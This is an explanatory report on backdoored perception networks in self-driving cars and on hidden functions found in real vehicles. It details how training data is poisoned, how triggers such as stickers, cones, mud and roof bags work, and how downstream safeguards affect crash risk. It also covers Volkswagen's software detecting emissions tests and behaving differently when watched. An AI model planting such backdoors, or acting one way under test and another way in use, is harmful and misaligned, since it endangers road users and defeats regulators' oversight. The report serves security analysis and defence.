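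In the cargo-bag trial, the backdoored network's detection rate on ordinary scans was 6 to 7 points below a clean network's, a far larger drop than in the illustrative example. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a vehicle combining lidar with a camera or radar might still detect the hidden car.

### Lanes: cones and mud

A lane-detection network outputs a series of points along each lane boundary. *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2022) used two traffic cones in a set arrangement on the adjacent lane as a trigger. The backdoor activates when the car comes within a certain distance of the cones. *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2024) pointed out that earlier attacks of this type assumed a fixed viewpoint and fixed conditions, but both change as a car moves. It proposed triggers designed to work despite these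 changes.

*Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (Liao, Cao and colleagues, 2025) presents DBALD, a method meant to create triggers that don't look out of place in the training images. It uses an image-generating model to add a little mud or a small cone to the road where changes to the image affect the network most. Altered labels train the network to miss the lanes, shift them sideways by 60 pixels, or rotate them by 9 degrees. The paper assumes an attacker who has access to the original training set, knows which network the victim will use, and poisons 10% of the images.

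The mud trigger was tested on four published networks. On TuSimple, a set of highway images, the average success rate ranged from 80.7 to 95.4%, depending on the network. On CULane, which has busier city scenes, it ranged from 66.5 to 76.4%. The figures for vanishing lanes are probably somewhat inflated, because the clean networks also missed some lanes in CULane. The 60-pixel shift, which succeeded 68 to 77% of the time on CULane, is better evidence because a clean network would seldom make that mistake.

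Clean accuracy fell by 0.1 to 3.1 points. CULane has about 34,000 test images, so the largest drop is unlikely to be noise, and a developer with a copy trained without the backdoor could have noticed it. On the two networks where Liao and colleagues compared careful placement with random placement, careful placement raised success rates by only 0.7 to 7.5 points, so an attacker who skipped that step would still have had a working backdoor.

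The road trial was less successful. Liao and colleagues photographed real cones of two shapes and colours at four closed-road sites, by day and by night, and fed 100 of the pictures to one of the poisoned networks. The sideways shift succeeded 57% of the time. When they used software to add rain, blur or partial obstruction to the same pictures, the rate fell to between 45 and 49%. The rain removed about a fifth of the attack's successes, though they call these drops slight. With only 100 pictures, the 57% could be off by as much as ten points either way. They attribute the lower rate in the road trial to not having retrained the network on pictures from the test sites. Someone planting a flaw in a real product would often face the same problem, because the sticker or cone on the road will never look exactly like the one in the training data.

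### Whole scenes

Segmentation networks assign a label such as "road" or "person" to every pixel in an image. An attacker who alters these labels in the training data can make a network label a car as road, part of an empty road as a car, or a pavement as road. Zhang, Tian and colleagues tried all three, and also made cars be labelled as people. Their attacker can alter some training images and labels but never sees the developer's network, so the attacker trains a substitute on similar images and uses it to choose the trigger's shape, size and position.

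Zhang, Tian and colleagues ran most of their experiments on ConvNeXt-T, a modern published network, and BDD100K, a public set of driving images. With 20% of the training images poisoned, 93 to 98% of the targeted pixels received the attacker's label, and with only 5% poisoned, 88 to 93% still did. On clean images, ConvNeXt-T's score, which measures the overlap between predicted and true regions, fell only slightly, from 63.2% to between 62.6 and 63.1%. The older PSPNet's clean score fell from 58.9% to 49.1% in the pavement attack, a drop a developer would notice, although the researchers describe the backdoored networks as comparable to clean ones.

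The success rate also depended on what the attacker wanted to hide. It was 94% for cars relabelled as road, 75% for pedestrians, 41% for riders and 1% for trains. Trains are rare in BDD100K, so the network had few examples to learn the false label from. The pedestrian figure matters most for road safety, and it is well below the headline results. Even relabelling 75% of the pixels doesn't necessarily hide a person, because the rest of the driving stack may still react to the remaining quarter.

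Two of their variants are more selective. In one, only the car that carries the trigger disappears, and other cars in the same image keep their labels. In the other, the trigger works only on a red car. At the highest of the three poisoning levels they tried for this variant, the model labelled 92% of the targeted pixels as road. A network can learn this combination just as it can learn to recognise a sticker, because a red car with a sticker is only a more specific pattern.

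All of these results come from digitally edited images. Zhang, Tian and colleagues discuss how someone might print the trigger and attach it to a parked vehicle, but they report no trial on a road.

### Which objects make good triggers

An attacker needs a trigger that rarely appears by chance, that someone can place without attracting attention, and that the network can recognise from a moving car. The objects in these experiments meet those needs to different degrees. The table's entries on chance appearance and placement are estimates, and its last column gives test results.

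| Trigger | Likelihood of appearing by chance | Effort to place it | Evidence on distance, angle and weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow sticker on a sign | Moderate, since people do put stickers on signs | A few seconds at the roadside | One photograph |
| Two cones in a set arrangement | Low for the arrangement, though cones are common | Someone has to step into a traffic lane | Works at a certain distance from the cones |
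| Cone of an unusual shape or colour | Low to moderate, depending on the design | Similar to the pair of cones | 57% in 100 photographs; 45% with simulated rain |
| Patch of mud | High, unless its colour or shape is distinctive | Easy, but rain or traffic may remove it | Liao and colleagues report edited images only |
| Cargo bag or ball on a car roof | High for the bag, low for the ball | The attacker needs a car in the right place | 89 to 97% from 30 m to 5 m, from behind and both sides |
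| Sticker on a red car | Very low | The attacker needs a red car in the right place | Edited images only |

A backdoor is more likely to be activated by accident somewhere in a fleet than in a single car. Suppose all cars of one model together pass ten million stop signs a day, and one sign in a million happens to carry something resembling the trigger. The backdoor would activate about ten times a day with no attacker present, and engineers investigating those failures might find the common factor.

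Researchers who design triggers try to prevent this. *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* reports that a search of common traffic datasets found no example of the two-cone pattern. Liao and colleagues required their triggers to differ from harmless objects in the data by a minimum amount on a standard measure of visual similarity. Both precautions depend on the dataset representing the roads where the cars will drive. A few thousand images can easily omit something that a large fleet encounters every day.

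The lidar results show how hard it can be to keep a trigger narrow. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues replaced the cargo bag they had trained the network to ignore with a cardboard box and then with a suitcase. The network still missed the Honda in 65 to 76% of scans. They present this as a strength, since the attacker doesn't need exactly the right bag. It is also a serious weakness, because families often drive with luggage on the roof, and a carmaker testing the network in the holiday season might well discover that it misses cars with loaded roofs. A trigger that still works despite rain, dirt and careless placement is also more likely to be set off by an unrelated object.

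Requiring two things at once, such as a sticker and a red car, makes accidental activation less likely without requiring a perfect copy of the sticker, but the attacker has to arrange both. *BadDreamer* uses a simpler trigger, a yellow rider. An attacker could activate it by cycling past in a yellow jacket, but other cyclists could activate it by accident if the network responds to yellow clothing in general.

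Distance limits small triggers most. In an image from a camera 1,920 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view, a 75-centimetre stop sign 60 metres away, where the car in the opening example began to brake, is about 21 pixels across. A 7.5-centimetre sticker on the sign is about two pixels across at that distance and about six at 20 metres. A network that can't make out the sticker until then may already have read the sign correctly in dozens of earlier images, so whether the late misreading causes a crash depends on the rest of the stack. Larger objects such as roof bags avoid most of this problem. In tests on recorded lidar data, a ball with a 20-centimetre radius hid 71% of vehicles, and one with a 40-centimetre radius hid 92%.

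Angle also causes problems for flat triggers. Gu and colleagues scaled their pasted stickers to the size of each sign but could not tilt them to match, because the dataset didn't record the signs' angles. Position can matter too. When Zhang, Tian and colleagues moved their trigger from the centre of a car to somewhere outside it, the share of the car's pixels that the model labelled as road fell from 94% to 70%. But moving the cargo bag 10 centimetres along the Honda's roof made little difference. Weather is the least tested of these conditions, because the rain in the lane experiment was simulated in software, which doesn't put drops on a lens or wash mud off a road.

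### What the experiments leave out

These experiments all used published networks and public datasets such as KITTI, CULane and BDD100K, not the software of a commercial vehicle. DBALD lists two of its eight authors as affiliated with the carmaker Changan, but it too tested public networks. A commercial developer may train on far more data, combine several sensors and check outputs against a map. Any of these could weaken an attack, but outsiders have little evidence on whether they do.

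The tests also cover only an early part of the driving stack. They count wrong labels in separate images or scans, whereas a real stack tracks objects over time and may discard a single odd reading. *BadDreamer* also measures the planned path, but only on one open-source system with clips from a front camera. Its planner never controlled a real or simulated car, so its mistakes could not affect the images that followed.

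Perhaps the largest gap is in the amount of poisoned data. The main results for lidar, lanes and segmentation came from poisoning 10 to 20% of the training set, and the lowest share in any driving result given here is 2%, in one lidar test. The dishonest labelling contractor in the earlier example altered 200 labels in a million, or 0.02%. If a backdoor needs a fixed share of the data, that contractor would almost certainly fail, and an attacker would need wide access to the data store or the training process.

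Ten per cent of TuSimple's training set is only about 360 images, and 2% of the lidar training set is about 65 scans. If an attack requires a fixed number of triggered examples, regardless of how much clean data surrounds them, a single contractor could poison even a very large dataset. These experiments can't show whether it does, because the datasets stayed roughly the same size, so the share and number of poisoned examples rose together. A carmaker could find out by planting the same few hundred triggered images in training sets of increasing size and measuring the attack's success rate each time.

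## When a perception error becomes a crash, and how many vehicles it reaches

A perception error causes a crash only if the rest of the driving stack acts on it and something is in the way. How likely that is depends on the error. Two earlier examples are the stop sign that a sticker turns into a speed-limit sign and the Honda that disappears from lidar scans because it has a cargo bag on its roof.

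### Many looks at the same object

A camera takes dozens of pictures of a stop sign as the car approaches, and a typical lidar scans the road ten times a second. A tracker combines these readings. It usually ignores an object until several frames have shown it, and keeps tracking the object briefly after it disappears from the readings. This removes stray errors, so a trigger that works in only some frames may have no effect.

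The same rule can help an attacker whose trigger works nearly every time, because the tracker would discard most of the remaining correct detections as noise. In the lidar road test, the backdoored network detected the Honda in only 3 to 11% of scans. If a tracker needs three detections in a row, and each scan independently has an 11% chance of detecting the Honda, the tracker would have about a 6% chance of registering the car over five seconds.

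It is also dangerous for driving software to stop tracking an object too soon. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, issued a recall in November 2026 after a collision involving one of its cars. The car had followed an officer's directions, but something then briefly hid the officer.

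Some cars keep road signs in memory much longer than ordinary tracking does, which typically drops an object within three seconds. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four recent models from best-selling US brands. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory.

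Their main experiment tested adversarial examples, not backdoors. The cars' networks were presumably clean, and the researchers had no access to them. They drove towards stop signs and 25 mph signs with stickers designed, using published methods, to hide the signs from neural networks. They tried 30 combinations of sign, method, car and the network used to design the sticker, three times each. The sticker never worked in 28 of the combinations. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers for networks the attacker had not seen. An attack counted as a success if the car did not display the sign to the driver, so the test did not measure braking. The cars also drove at only 5 mph, in sunshine.

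This is the best evidence that an attack's success rate against a model overstates its success rate against a vehicle. Sign memory is probably part of the reason. The car stores a sign after one correct reading, so a sticker has to hide the sign every time the car could detect it. When Wang and colleagues accounted for this, the success rates of some published attacks fell from 50–90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker knew everything about the network.

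Laboratory figures can also be too low. The two combinations that worked hid the stop sign from the same car in all three runs, although the original papers had reported success rates on unfamiliar networks below 50% for both methods and below 20% for one. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) had already reported consistently fooling a commercial car's sign recognition in real driving.

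The 28 failures show little about backdoors, because an attacker who plants one doesn't have to guess which pattern will fool an unfamiliar network. The finding about memory is more relevant. The sticker on the stop sign is only about two pixels wide at 60 metres, so a car with sign memory may detect and store the stop sign before the trigger is visible. But memory also makes false signs easier to create, because a single false detection is enough. The car could store both a stop sign and a speed-limit sign for the same post, and its behaviour would then depend on which one the planner follows.

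### Other sensors and the map

Sensor fusion combines readings from cameras, lidar and radar. If each sensor has its own detection software, one can make up for another's error. Suppose the lidar network misses the Honda in 90% of scans and the radar misses it in 5%. If the errors are independent and the car accepts a detection from either sensor, it misses the Honda 4.5% of the time. If it requires a detection from both, it misses the Honda 90.5% of the time.

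Designers have a reason to require agreement, because a car that braked for every false radar echo would brake for bridges and metal plates in the road. As with sign memory, the rule that best prevents missed objects also accepts more false ones.

Fusion helps much less with the stop sign. Radar can't read it. Lidar may detect the sign, and perhaps its shape at close range, but usually not the word on it.

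The 4.5% figure also depends on the errors being independent, and a poisoned dataset can make them occur together. If a labeller draws one box around a car and software copies it into both the camera and the lidar data, removing that box teaches both networks to ignore the car. Some designs feed data from all the sensors into one network, and an attacker could train that network to disregard the lidar whenever the trigger appears in the camera image. *Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites attacks that produced matching errors in camera and lidar data, though these were attacks on finished systems, not backdoors.

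A map that lists the stop sign would compensate for the misreading if the planner stops for every stop sign on the map or detected by the camera. It would not help with the hidden Honda, because maps don't list other vehicles. Temporary signs and roadworks are also often missing from maps.

### Planning and emergency braking

If nothing has corrected the sign error by this point, the car drives into the junction without stopping. Most of the time, this would result in a traffic violation but not a crash. If 300 vehicles an hour use the crossing road and the car needs two seconds to cross, another vehicle would arrive during about 15% of crossings. The sticker changes only how the car classifies the sign, so the car can still detect that vehicle and brake for it. A crash becomes likely when a building or a parked van blocks the view, or when the other vehicle is already too close.

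The hidden Honda is more dangerous because the planner has no detected obstacle to slow down for. The last safeguard is automatic emergency braking, which brakes hard when a collision seems imminent. A car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 16 metres to stop if it brakes at 8 metres per second squared after a 0.3-second delay. In the lidar test, the Honda stayed hidden in most scans down to 5 metres, so an emergency braking system that relied on the same network would usually act too late. Even if the system detected a stationary Honda at 10 metres, the car would hit it at about 36 km/h.

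An emergency brake with its own radar and separately developed software could stop the car in time, but it would not make the car obey the stop sign, because emergency brakes react to obstacles. None of the earlier checks would catch a flaw in the controller itself, such as the altered cruise control.

### When perception feeds straight into action

These safeguards need something to check, such as a list of detected objects, which an end-to-end stack may not provide. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* points out that small errors can also build up, because each action changes what the camera sees next.

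*BadDreamer* is the most relevant experiment here because it follows a backdoor from the camera to the planned path. To poison the video-predicting world model, the researchers took eight-frame clips from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, and inserted an oncoming delivery rider with a yellow helmet into the first four frames. They left the last four as recorded, so the world model learned that the rider disappears. They then trained the component that chooses the car's path on unaltered driving paths, so someone checking those paths for tampering would find nothing.

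The table gives results for clips in which the rider appeared in all four opening frames. A path counted as unsafe if the car should have slowed, yielded or stopped but kept going.

| Share of poisoned clips in training | Rider missing from predicted video | Unsafe path | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| 2.5% | 86.2% | 83.8% | 70.0% |
| 5% | 92.5% | 90.3% | 86.2% |

The poisoned models did slightly better than the clean one on ordinary clips, so the usual tests would not have revealed the backdoor. The backdoor was less reliable when the rider appeared in only some of the opening frames, with the combined rate for the 5% version falling to 64.8%. Similar objects also triggered it. A yellow bicycle produced both errors in 31.4% of cases and a rider in blue did so in 24.6%, which might expose the flaw in a city with many delivery riders.

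These are rates of unsafe plans, not crashes. The system never drove a car, and it had no lidar or separate emergency brake that could intervene. The size of the test is unclear because the paper lists 28 validation clips with the trigger for the 5% version, but no whole number out of 28 gives 92.5%.

### Aims other than a crash

An attacker may want to divert a passenger or cargo to another destination. Sun and colleagues tried to redirect a self-driving car by driving another car, with a screen on its back, about 12 metres ahead of it. The screen showed patterns computed to make the self-driving car steer left, steer right or go straight. A rear-facing camera tracked its response, and software changed the pattern when the self-driving car drifted off the attacker's route.

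They tested the attack in CARLA, a driving simulator, on 39 routes with one to three junctions. Against each of two published driving models, it brought the car to the chosen destination on 34 of the 39 routes. It was less reliable on longer routes. Against one of the models, SimLingo, it succeeded on 12 of 13 routes with one junction and 10 of 13 with three. They also tried one route in 14 combinations of weather and light, and the attack failed in three, two with heavy rain and one with a low sun. In the much simpler physical test, a model car indoors steered in response to patterns on a phone, but did not have to find its way through a city.

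The hijacked cars drove fairly normally. They ran no red lights and braked hard less often, on average, than cars not under attack. But they failed to make a required second stop at two of five stop signs, because they had already stopped once behind the attacker's car. A test that checked only for collisions and sudden braking could easily miss the hijacking.

This attack used adversarial patterns against clean models. Someone who could plant a backdoor might train the model to follow a car with a particular marking, with no need for the screen, but the study did not test this. The models it tested also relied mainly on a front camera. Sun and colleagues suggest checking camera-based decisions against maps, satellite positioning and motion sensors. A robotaxi operator that compares each car's position with its planned route could notice a wrong turn within a block, though the passenger would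 still be in the car.

An attacker who wants disruption or a ransom may only need to make enough cars stop, since hundreds of stopped cars can block a city. Sun and colleagues cite earlier work in which harmless-looking objects caused cautious planners to stop the car and keep it stopped.

### One release in a whole fleet

Safety calculations often assume that failures are independent. Under that assumption, if each car has a one-in-a-million chance of failing in a given minute, two particular cars have a one-in-a-trillion chance of both failing in that minute. But if both run the same flawed software and encounter the same trigger, both will probably fail. A second computer in the car doesn't protect against the flaw if it runs a copy of the same model.

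Waymo's recalls show how widely one release can spread a defect. In May 2026 the company recalled 3,791 vehicles because they might drive into floodwater, and regulators estimated that all of them had the defect, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026). It issued another recall in June after robotaxis entered closed freeway construction zones at least 13 times, six in Phoenix and seven in San Francisco, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026). Nobody planted either defect, and the failures were spread out because the cars encountered floods and roadworks at different times.

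Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the fleet had grown to 4,488 driverless vehicles by November and that Waymo recalled all of them. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, cites a Semafor report that the company wants 8,000 by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later. Privately owned cars with driver assistance are far more numerous, but they have a driver who can still brake. Toyota alone sold about 1.9 million vehicles in the United States in 2023, according to figures cited by Wang and colleagues.

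A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 caused the same difficulty for many robotaxis at once. It affected 130,000 homes and businesses and switched off traffic lights across the city. Fortune (2025) reported that some Waymo cars stopped abruptly at junctions and others stopped in the middle, forcing other drivers to swerve around them. Waymo suspended its service.

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that Saturday. But a car sometimes requests confirmation before crossing, and so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed. If, for example, 1,000 cars each send one request an hour and each answer takes a minute, about 17 people could keep up. If each car sends a request every ten minutes, the operator needs 100 people. A planted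 flaw could cause the same blockage on an ordinary day just by lowering the software's confidence, so that cars request confirmation more often.

California Insider's *Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stopped, Blocked Roads During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety, asked what would have happened in an earthquake, with "thousands of robotaxis blocking the road". San Francisco did not have that many even months later. Herger's *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* (2026) relays Bloomberg estimates from September 2026 of more than 1,200 Waymo cars in the San Francisco area and more than 900 in Los Angeles. Even 1,200 stopped cars could delay ambulances and fire engines.

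### Triggers tied to a place or a date

How many cars a planted flaw affects depends largely on its trigger. The table covers the case where the flaw is in every Waymo car's software.

| Trigger | Where the attacker would put the flaw | Cars it could affect | What someone must do on the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sticker on one stop sign | Perception model | Those that pass before the operator reacts | Put up the sticker |
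| Bag on a car roof | Perception model | Those that meet that car | Drive the car |
| Coordinates of San Francisco | Software that receives the car's position | More than 1,200 | Nothing |
| A date and time | Software that reads the clock | Up to 4,488, if all are driving | Nothing |

A sticker lets an attacker choose the victim and the moment, but it affects a fleet slowly. Each additional junction needs another sticker, and the first serious crash could lead the operator to stop every car. A date trigger could affect the whole fleet before anyone can respond.

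However, date and location triggers may be easier to find. A network that receives only camera images has no clock or coordinates, so the attacker would normally put the condition in ordinary code, where a reviewer could read it, as with Lu's kill switch at Eaton. A perception model could instead learn to respond to an existing landmark, but test cars in that city would probably drive past it too. Location triggers are harder to find in models that take the car's position as an input, because these models could learn a trigger that doesn't appear in any line of code.

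Central control of a fleet also helps the defender. Waymo restricted its whole fleet on 20 April 2026, the same day one of its cars drove into floodwater, and it could do so because it owns every car. A lasting repair can take much longer. In November, five months after the construction-zone recall, Waymo was still working on a remedy for closed freeway lanes, even though it knew which situations caused the problem. After a planted flaw was triggered, engineers might not know what had triggered it. They could return to an earlier release only if they knew of one that predated the flaw.

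## Hidden functions found in real vehicles

Waymo's defects were accidents, but three other cases come closer to a planted flaw. Volkswagen has admitted hiding a function in its diesel cars, and the Polish trainmaker Newag denies hiding one in its trains. A transport operator in Oslo found that the Chinese maker of some of its buses had remote access to them, though this access may not be a planted flaw.

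### Volkswagen's emissions software

Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected when a car was undergoing an emissions test. Regulators run these tests on a chassis dynamometer, which holds the car in place while its wheels turn, and the car has to follow a published speed profile. One US profile, FTP-75, lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 17.8 km. The software compared each trip with profiles like this one, and the engine ran cleanly as long as the trip matched. Once it stopped matching, the software cut back some emission controls, and some cars then emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful gases.

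Contag, Li and colleagues, in *How They Did It* (2017), reconstructed the detector from technical documents and from the engine computer's firmware, the program stored inside it. The function's name was "acoustic condition". When the engine started, the software treated the car as under test, provided that the temperatures and air pressure were within wide limits. It then measured the time t since the car first exceeded a set speed, and the distance d the car had covered. Each stored profile had a lower and an upper curve, and the software checked whether

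d_lower(t) ≤ d ≤ d_upper(t)

If the distance left this band even once, the software ruled out that profile for the rest of the trip. For example, a car that covers 20 km of motorway in its first ten minutes can't be taking the FTP-75 test, which takes half an hour to cover less than that. Once the software had ruled out every profile (a 2009 version had seven), it switched to its road settings.

If the detector mistook a real trip for a test, the car only ran cleanly for longer, but the opposite mistake could make it fail the test. General Motors used a much cruder signal in its Cadillacs from 1991 to 1995. Testers kept the air conditioning off, and whenever a driver turned it on, the software switched to a richer fuel mixture that pushed carbon monoxide emissions over the limit. The company paid an $11 million fine and had to recall the cars.

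Volkswagen's motive was partly to protect the soot filter. Feeding exhaust gas back into the engine reduces nitrogen oxides but produces more soot, which wears out the filter. According to a complaint by New York's attorney general, which Contag and colleagues cite, the filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles under normal load, and Volkswagen had to make it last 120,000.

Contag and colleagues found strong evidence that Bosch created the detector and Volkswagen then enabled it. Bosch supplied the engine computer and its software, and carmakers adjusted that software by setting constants, including the curves for each test. Some of the evidence comes from documents with Bosch's copyright notice that circulated among car-tuning enthusiasts. The researchers could not be certain that the documents were authentic, but they checked key parts against the firmware.

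This software let about a dozen models pass official emissions tests over at least six years. Measurements on the road eventually exposed it. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published emissions measurements they had taken with portable equipment in diesel cars on ordinary roads. Two Volkswagens had emitted many times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

In December 2014, while California's regulator was investigating, Volkswagen appears to have released Passat firmware with an improved emissions-test detector. Drivers don't need to steer on a dynamometer, so for three of its ten profiles, the new version also classified the drive as not a test if the steering wheel was turned more than 20 degrees for over a second. The US Environmental Protection Agency formally accused the company on 18 September 2015.

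The road measurements showed that the cars behaved differently outside the laboratory, but not why. Felix Domke, an independent researcher who later worked with Contag, found the function in the firmware of his own Volkswagen Sharan. In a talk transcribed on Amara, he said he confirmed it by driving the test cycle and recording the car's data.

Contag and colleagues then built a tool, CurveDiff, to look for the same function in other firmware. It searches for code that reads two curves at the same point in time and uses both results to check a distance, then compares the curves with published test cycles. The tool analysed 924 of 963 firmware images, usually in under two minutes each. It found a potential defeat device, the legal term for software that weakens emission controls outside the test, in 406 images. At least one profile was active in 333 of those.

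The images came from a Volkswagen repair portal and from car tuners, and many were different versions of software for the same model, so the 44% figure is not the share of Volkswagen's diesel cars that cheated. A detector could also be present without changing anything. The researchers confirmed that it affected the exhaust recirculation settings in 247 images. The tool still found detectors in images dated October 2016, a year after the scandal broke, though other conditions may have affected whether they worked.

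CurveDiff can only find detectors of the kind it was built for. The Fiat 500X used the same type of Bosch computer, and Contag and colleagues examined its software manually and found a simple timer. After 26 minutes and 40 seconds, roughly the length of a standard test, the car began to clean its nitrogen oxide catalyst less often. Fiat Chrysler had denied that its diesel cars could detect a laboratory test, and the timer arguably doesn't contradict this, because it responds only to elapsed time. Kirill Levchenko, one of the researchers, concluded in UC San Diego's *Researchers Find Computer Code that Volkswagen Used to Cheat Emissions Tests* that "dynamometer testing is just not enough anymore".

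### Newag's trains

In 2022 several of Newag's Impuls trains, which run on regional lines in Poland, would not start after other companies had serviced them. Radio Kraków reported that experts who examined the failures found that a train would not start if its GPS position showed it had spent ten days at a competitor's workshop. Rollingstock World describes two other reported patterns, in which trains failed after travelling a million kilometres or stopped working after 21 November 2022 for no apparent reason.

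One of the workshops, SPS Mieczkowski, won a contract in 2021 to overhaul 11 trains for the regional operator Koleje Dolnośląskie, beating a bid from Newag. According to Notes from Poland (2023), SPS could find no error, and the operator imposed penalties that eventually reached 2 million zloty (€462,000). The operator decided that SPS lacked the know-how and sent the trains back to Newag, which charged an additional fee and found that they worked. Newag's accusers believe it planted the code to win this kind of servicing work.

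In *Czy polska kolej jest bezpieczna?* (2025), Newag denies ever building anything into its trains to make them fail or to stop competitors from servicing them. It argues that it had no motive, because maintenance is only about 5% of its business and breakdowns damage the reputation it needs to sell new trains. It blames the failures on SPS, which it says took on the work without the necessary software, licence or skills.

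The point about reputation is partly persuasive, since an operator that distrusts its supplier may buy its next trains elsewhere. But a lock that acted only in other workshops would make those workshops look incompetent, which is how Koleje Dolnośląskie at first interpreted the failures. The 5% figure is weaker evidence, because a company with little maintenance work may want more of it. Newag also suggests that hacking may have caused faults in the software, but that can't explain why the trains initially wouldn't start, since Newag itself writes that the hackers made it possible to start them.

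The 11 trains had been in service for about four years when the operator ordered the overhaul, so they must have passed the checks needed to carry passengers. Those checks might not have revealed a lock that activated only in a competitor's workshop. They may also have come too early, since Radio Kraków reported that the experts believed Newag introduced the faults in 2022, long after delivering the trains.

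SPS hired Dragon Sector, a group of ethical hackers, to analyse the software in the trains' controllers. The group announced that it had found an undocumented locking code. Newag accuses the hackers of swapping computers between trains, breaking technical protections and decompiling the program, which means converting it back into human-readable code. In a statement quoted by Railway Technology, Dragon Sector said it had not altered the controllers' code and all the trains still ran the original software. If so, independent experts can examine the same code and settle much of the dispute.

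Polish authorities have been investigating but have published few findings. In February 2024 Bilewicz (2024), then acting National Prosecutor, told the speaker of parliament that prosecutors in Kraków were investigating whether someone had deceived the users of several dozen Newag trains and caused them financial loss. He gave no results because the investigation was still under way. The competition authority also opened a preliminary inquiry. According to Newag, the authority had refused to open a case in 2022 because it considered the matter a civil dispute.

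Newag has sued SPS and members of Dragon Sector. Krechetov and Savenkova reported in July 2024 that the first case had begun in Warsaw and that SPS was preparing a counterclaim. Spider's Web's *Polski producent pociągów pozywa hakerów. Firma ma tupet po tym co robiła* (2026) reports that by March 2026 Newag was demanding more than 6.4 million zloty in Warsaw for copyright infringement and unfair competition, and more than 5.1 million in Gdańsk over claims that included damage to its reputation. Both cases were still open. The article, which is openly hostile to Newag, also reports that expert witnesses and security specialists have described the locks as deliberate.

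In its copyright claim, Newag argues that only a lawful holder of the software may decompile it, and that neither SPS nor the operator was one. Spider's Web cites EU court rulings that allow reverse engineering for purposes such as correcting errors. If Newag wins on this point, a workshop that suspects a hidden function may need the manufacturer's permission to look for it.

### Remote access to buses in Oslo

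The Chinese company Yutong can use the mobile network to update software and diagnose faults on some of its electric buses. Ruter, which runs public transport in Oslo and the surrounding region, found that this access extended to the system controlling the battery and power supply. Yutong could therefore, in theory, stop a bus or make it unusable, according to the Associated Press's *Chinese-Made Buses Can be Halted Remotely*. Ruter also found that nobody could drive the buses remotely and that their cameras were not connected to the internet.

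Yutong, which built the access itself, called remote control of its buses "technically impossible" in Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*. It said it installs updates only with the operator's explicit approval, and that they affect comfort, display and diagnostic functions but not vehicle control. It also said it stores data from European buses in Frankfurt and uses the data only for maintenance and to improve performance.

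Ruter already had more than 100 Yutong buses in its fleet. Tests done before a bus enters service would not normally treat a working update link as a fault, because many manufacturers offer one. Ruter looked for the link deliberately. EMTA's *Comprehensive safety testing for cyber risks of electric buses in Oslo* (2025) describes how Ruter took a new Yutong bus and a three-year-old bus from the Dutch manufacturer VDL into a mountain to isolate them from outside signals. A photo caption in Newsday dates one test to 14 August 2025. The Dutch bus could not receive updates over the air, which removes this risk but means someone has to install security fixes another way.

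After the tests, Ruter said it would set stricter security requirements for future purchases and add firewalls to keep control of the buses local. It also plans to delay incoming signals so it can inspect updates before they reach a bus. Inspection may reveal which systems an update would change but is less likely to reveal a trigger hidden in a large program.

Ruter and Yutong disagree less than the headlines suggest. Ruter never claimed that Yutong could steer or drive a bus, and the two companies now mainly dispute whether Yutong's access would let it stop one. Yutong's promise to ask for approval doesn't settle this, because Yutong could make that promise and still be able to stop a bus. An engineer could find out by checking which commands the battery and power systems accept over the network, and whether the operator can block them.

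None of this is evidence that Yutong has stopped a bus or intends to. Ruter said that the access "in theory" could "be exploited to affect the bus" (Fortune, 2025). *Vehicles with OTA Capabilities* (2026), a commentary from the Singapore research institute RSIS, goes further and states that Ruter concluded the buses posed a national security risk. Such access does make an attack easier for the manufacturer, a government that pressures it or a criminal who breaks into its servers. Waymo has similar remote control over its own fleet.

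The consequences would be greater in a vehicle that drives itself. *Cybersecurity gaps in Norwegian Yutong buses?* (Schaal, 2025) quotes Ruter as comparing the buses' current functions with those of 2016 passenger cars, and as saying that the risk would increase with driver assistance and autonomy without measures taken in advance.

### From engines and trains to perception models

Only the Volkswagen case clearly has all three marks of a planted flaw.

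| Case | Did someone build it deliberately? | Who didn't know about it? | Who controls when it acts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | Yes, as the company admits | Regulators and buyers | The carmaker, in advance, through the stored test profiles |
| Newag | Disputed | Operators and other workshops, if the allegation is true | Allegedly Newag, in advance, through places, distances and dates |
| Yutong | Yes, for updates and diagnostics | Unclear, since Yutong says operators approve updates | Yutong, at any time, if its access works as Ruter describes |

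Volkswagen's software is strong evidence that a hidden function can pass official tests for years. It behaved well during the test and badly on most other trips, so anyone with the right equipment could find the problem by driving on an ordinary road. But road measurements like those that exposed Volkswagen would probably miss the stop-sign backdoor, which acts only when the sticker is in view.

The alleged lock in Newag's trains is a closer match, since it would have stayed inactive in normal service. It came to light because its supposed purpose required it to activate repeatedly, whenever a competitor serviced a train. Someone who wanted to cause a single crash could use a trigger that had never occurred before, so there would be no earlier strange failures to investigate.

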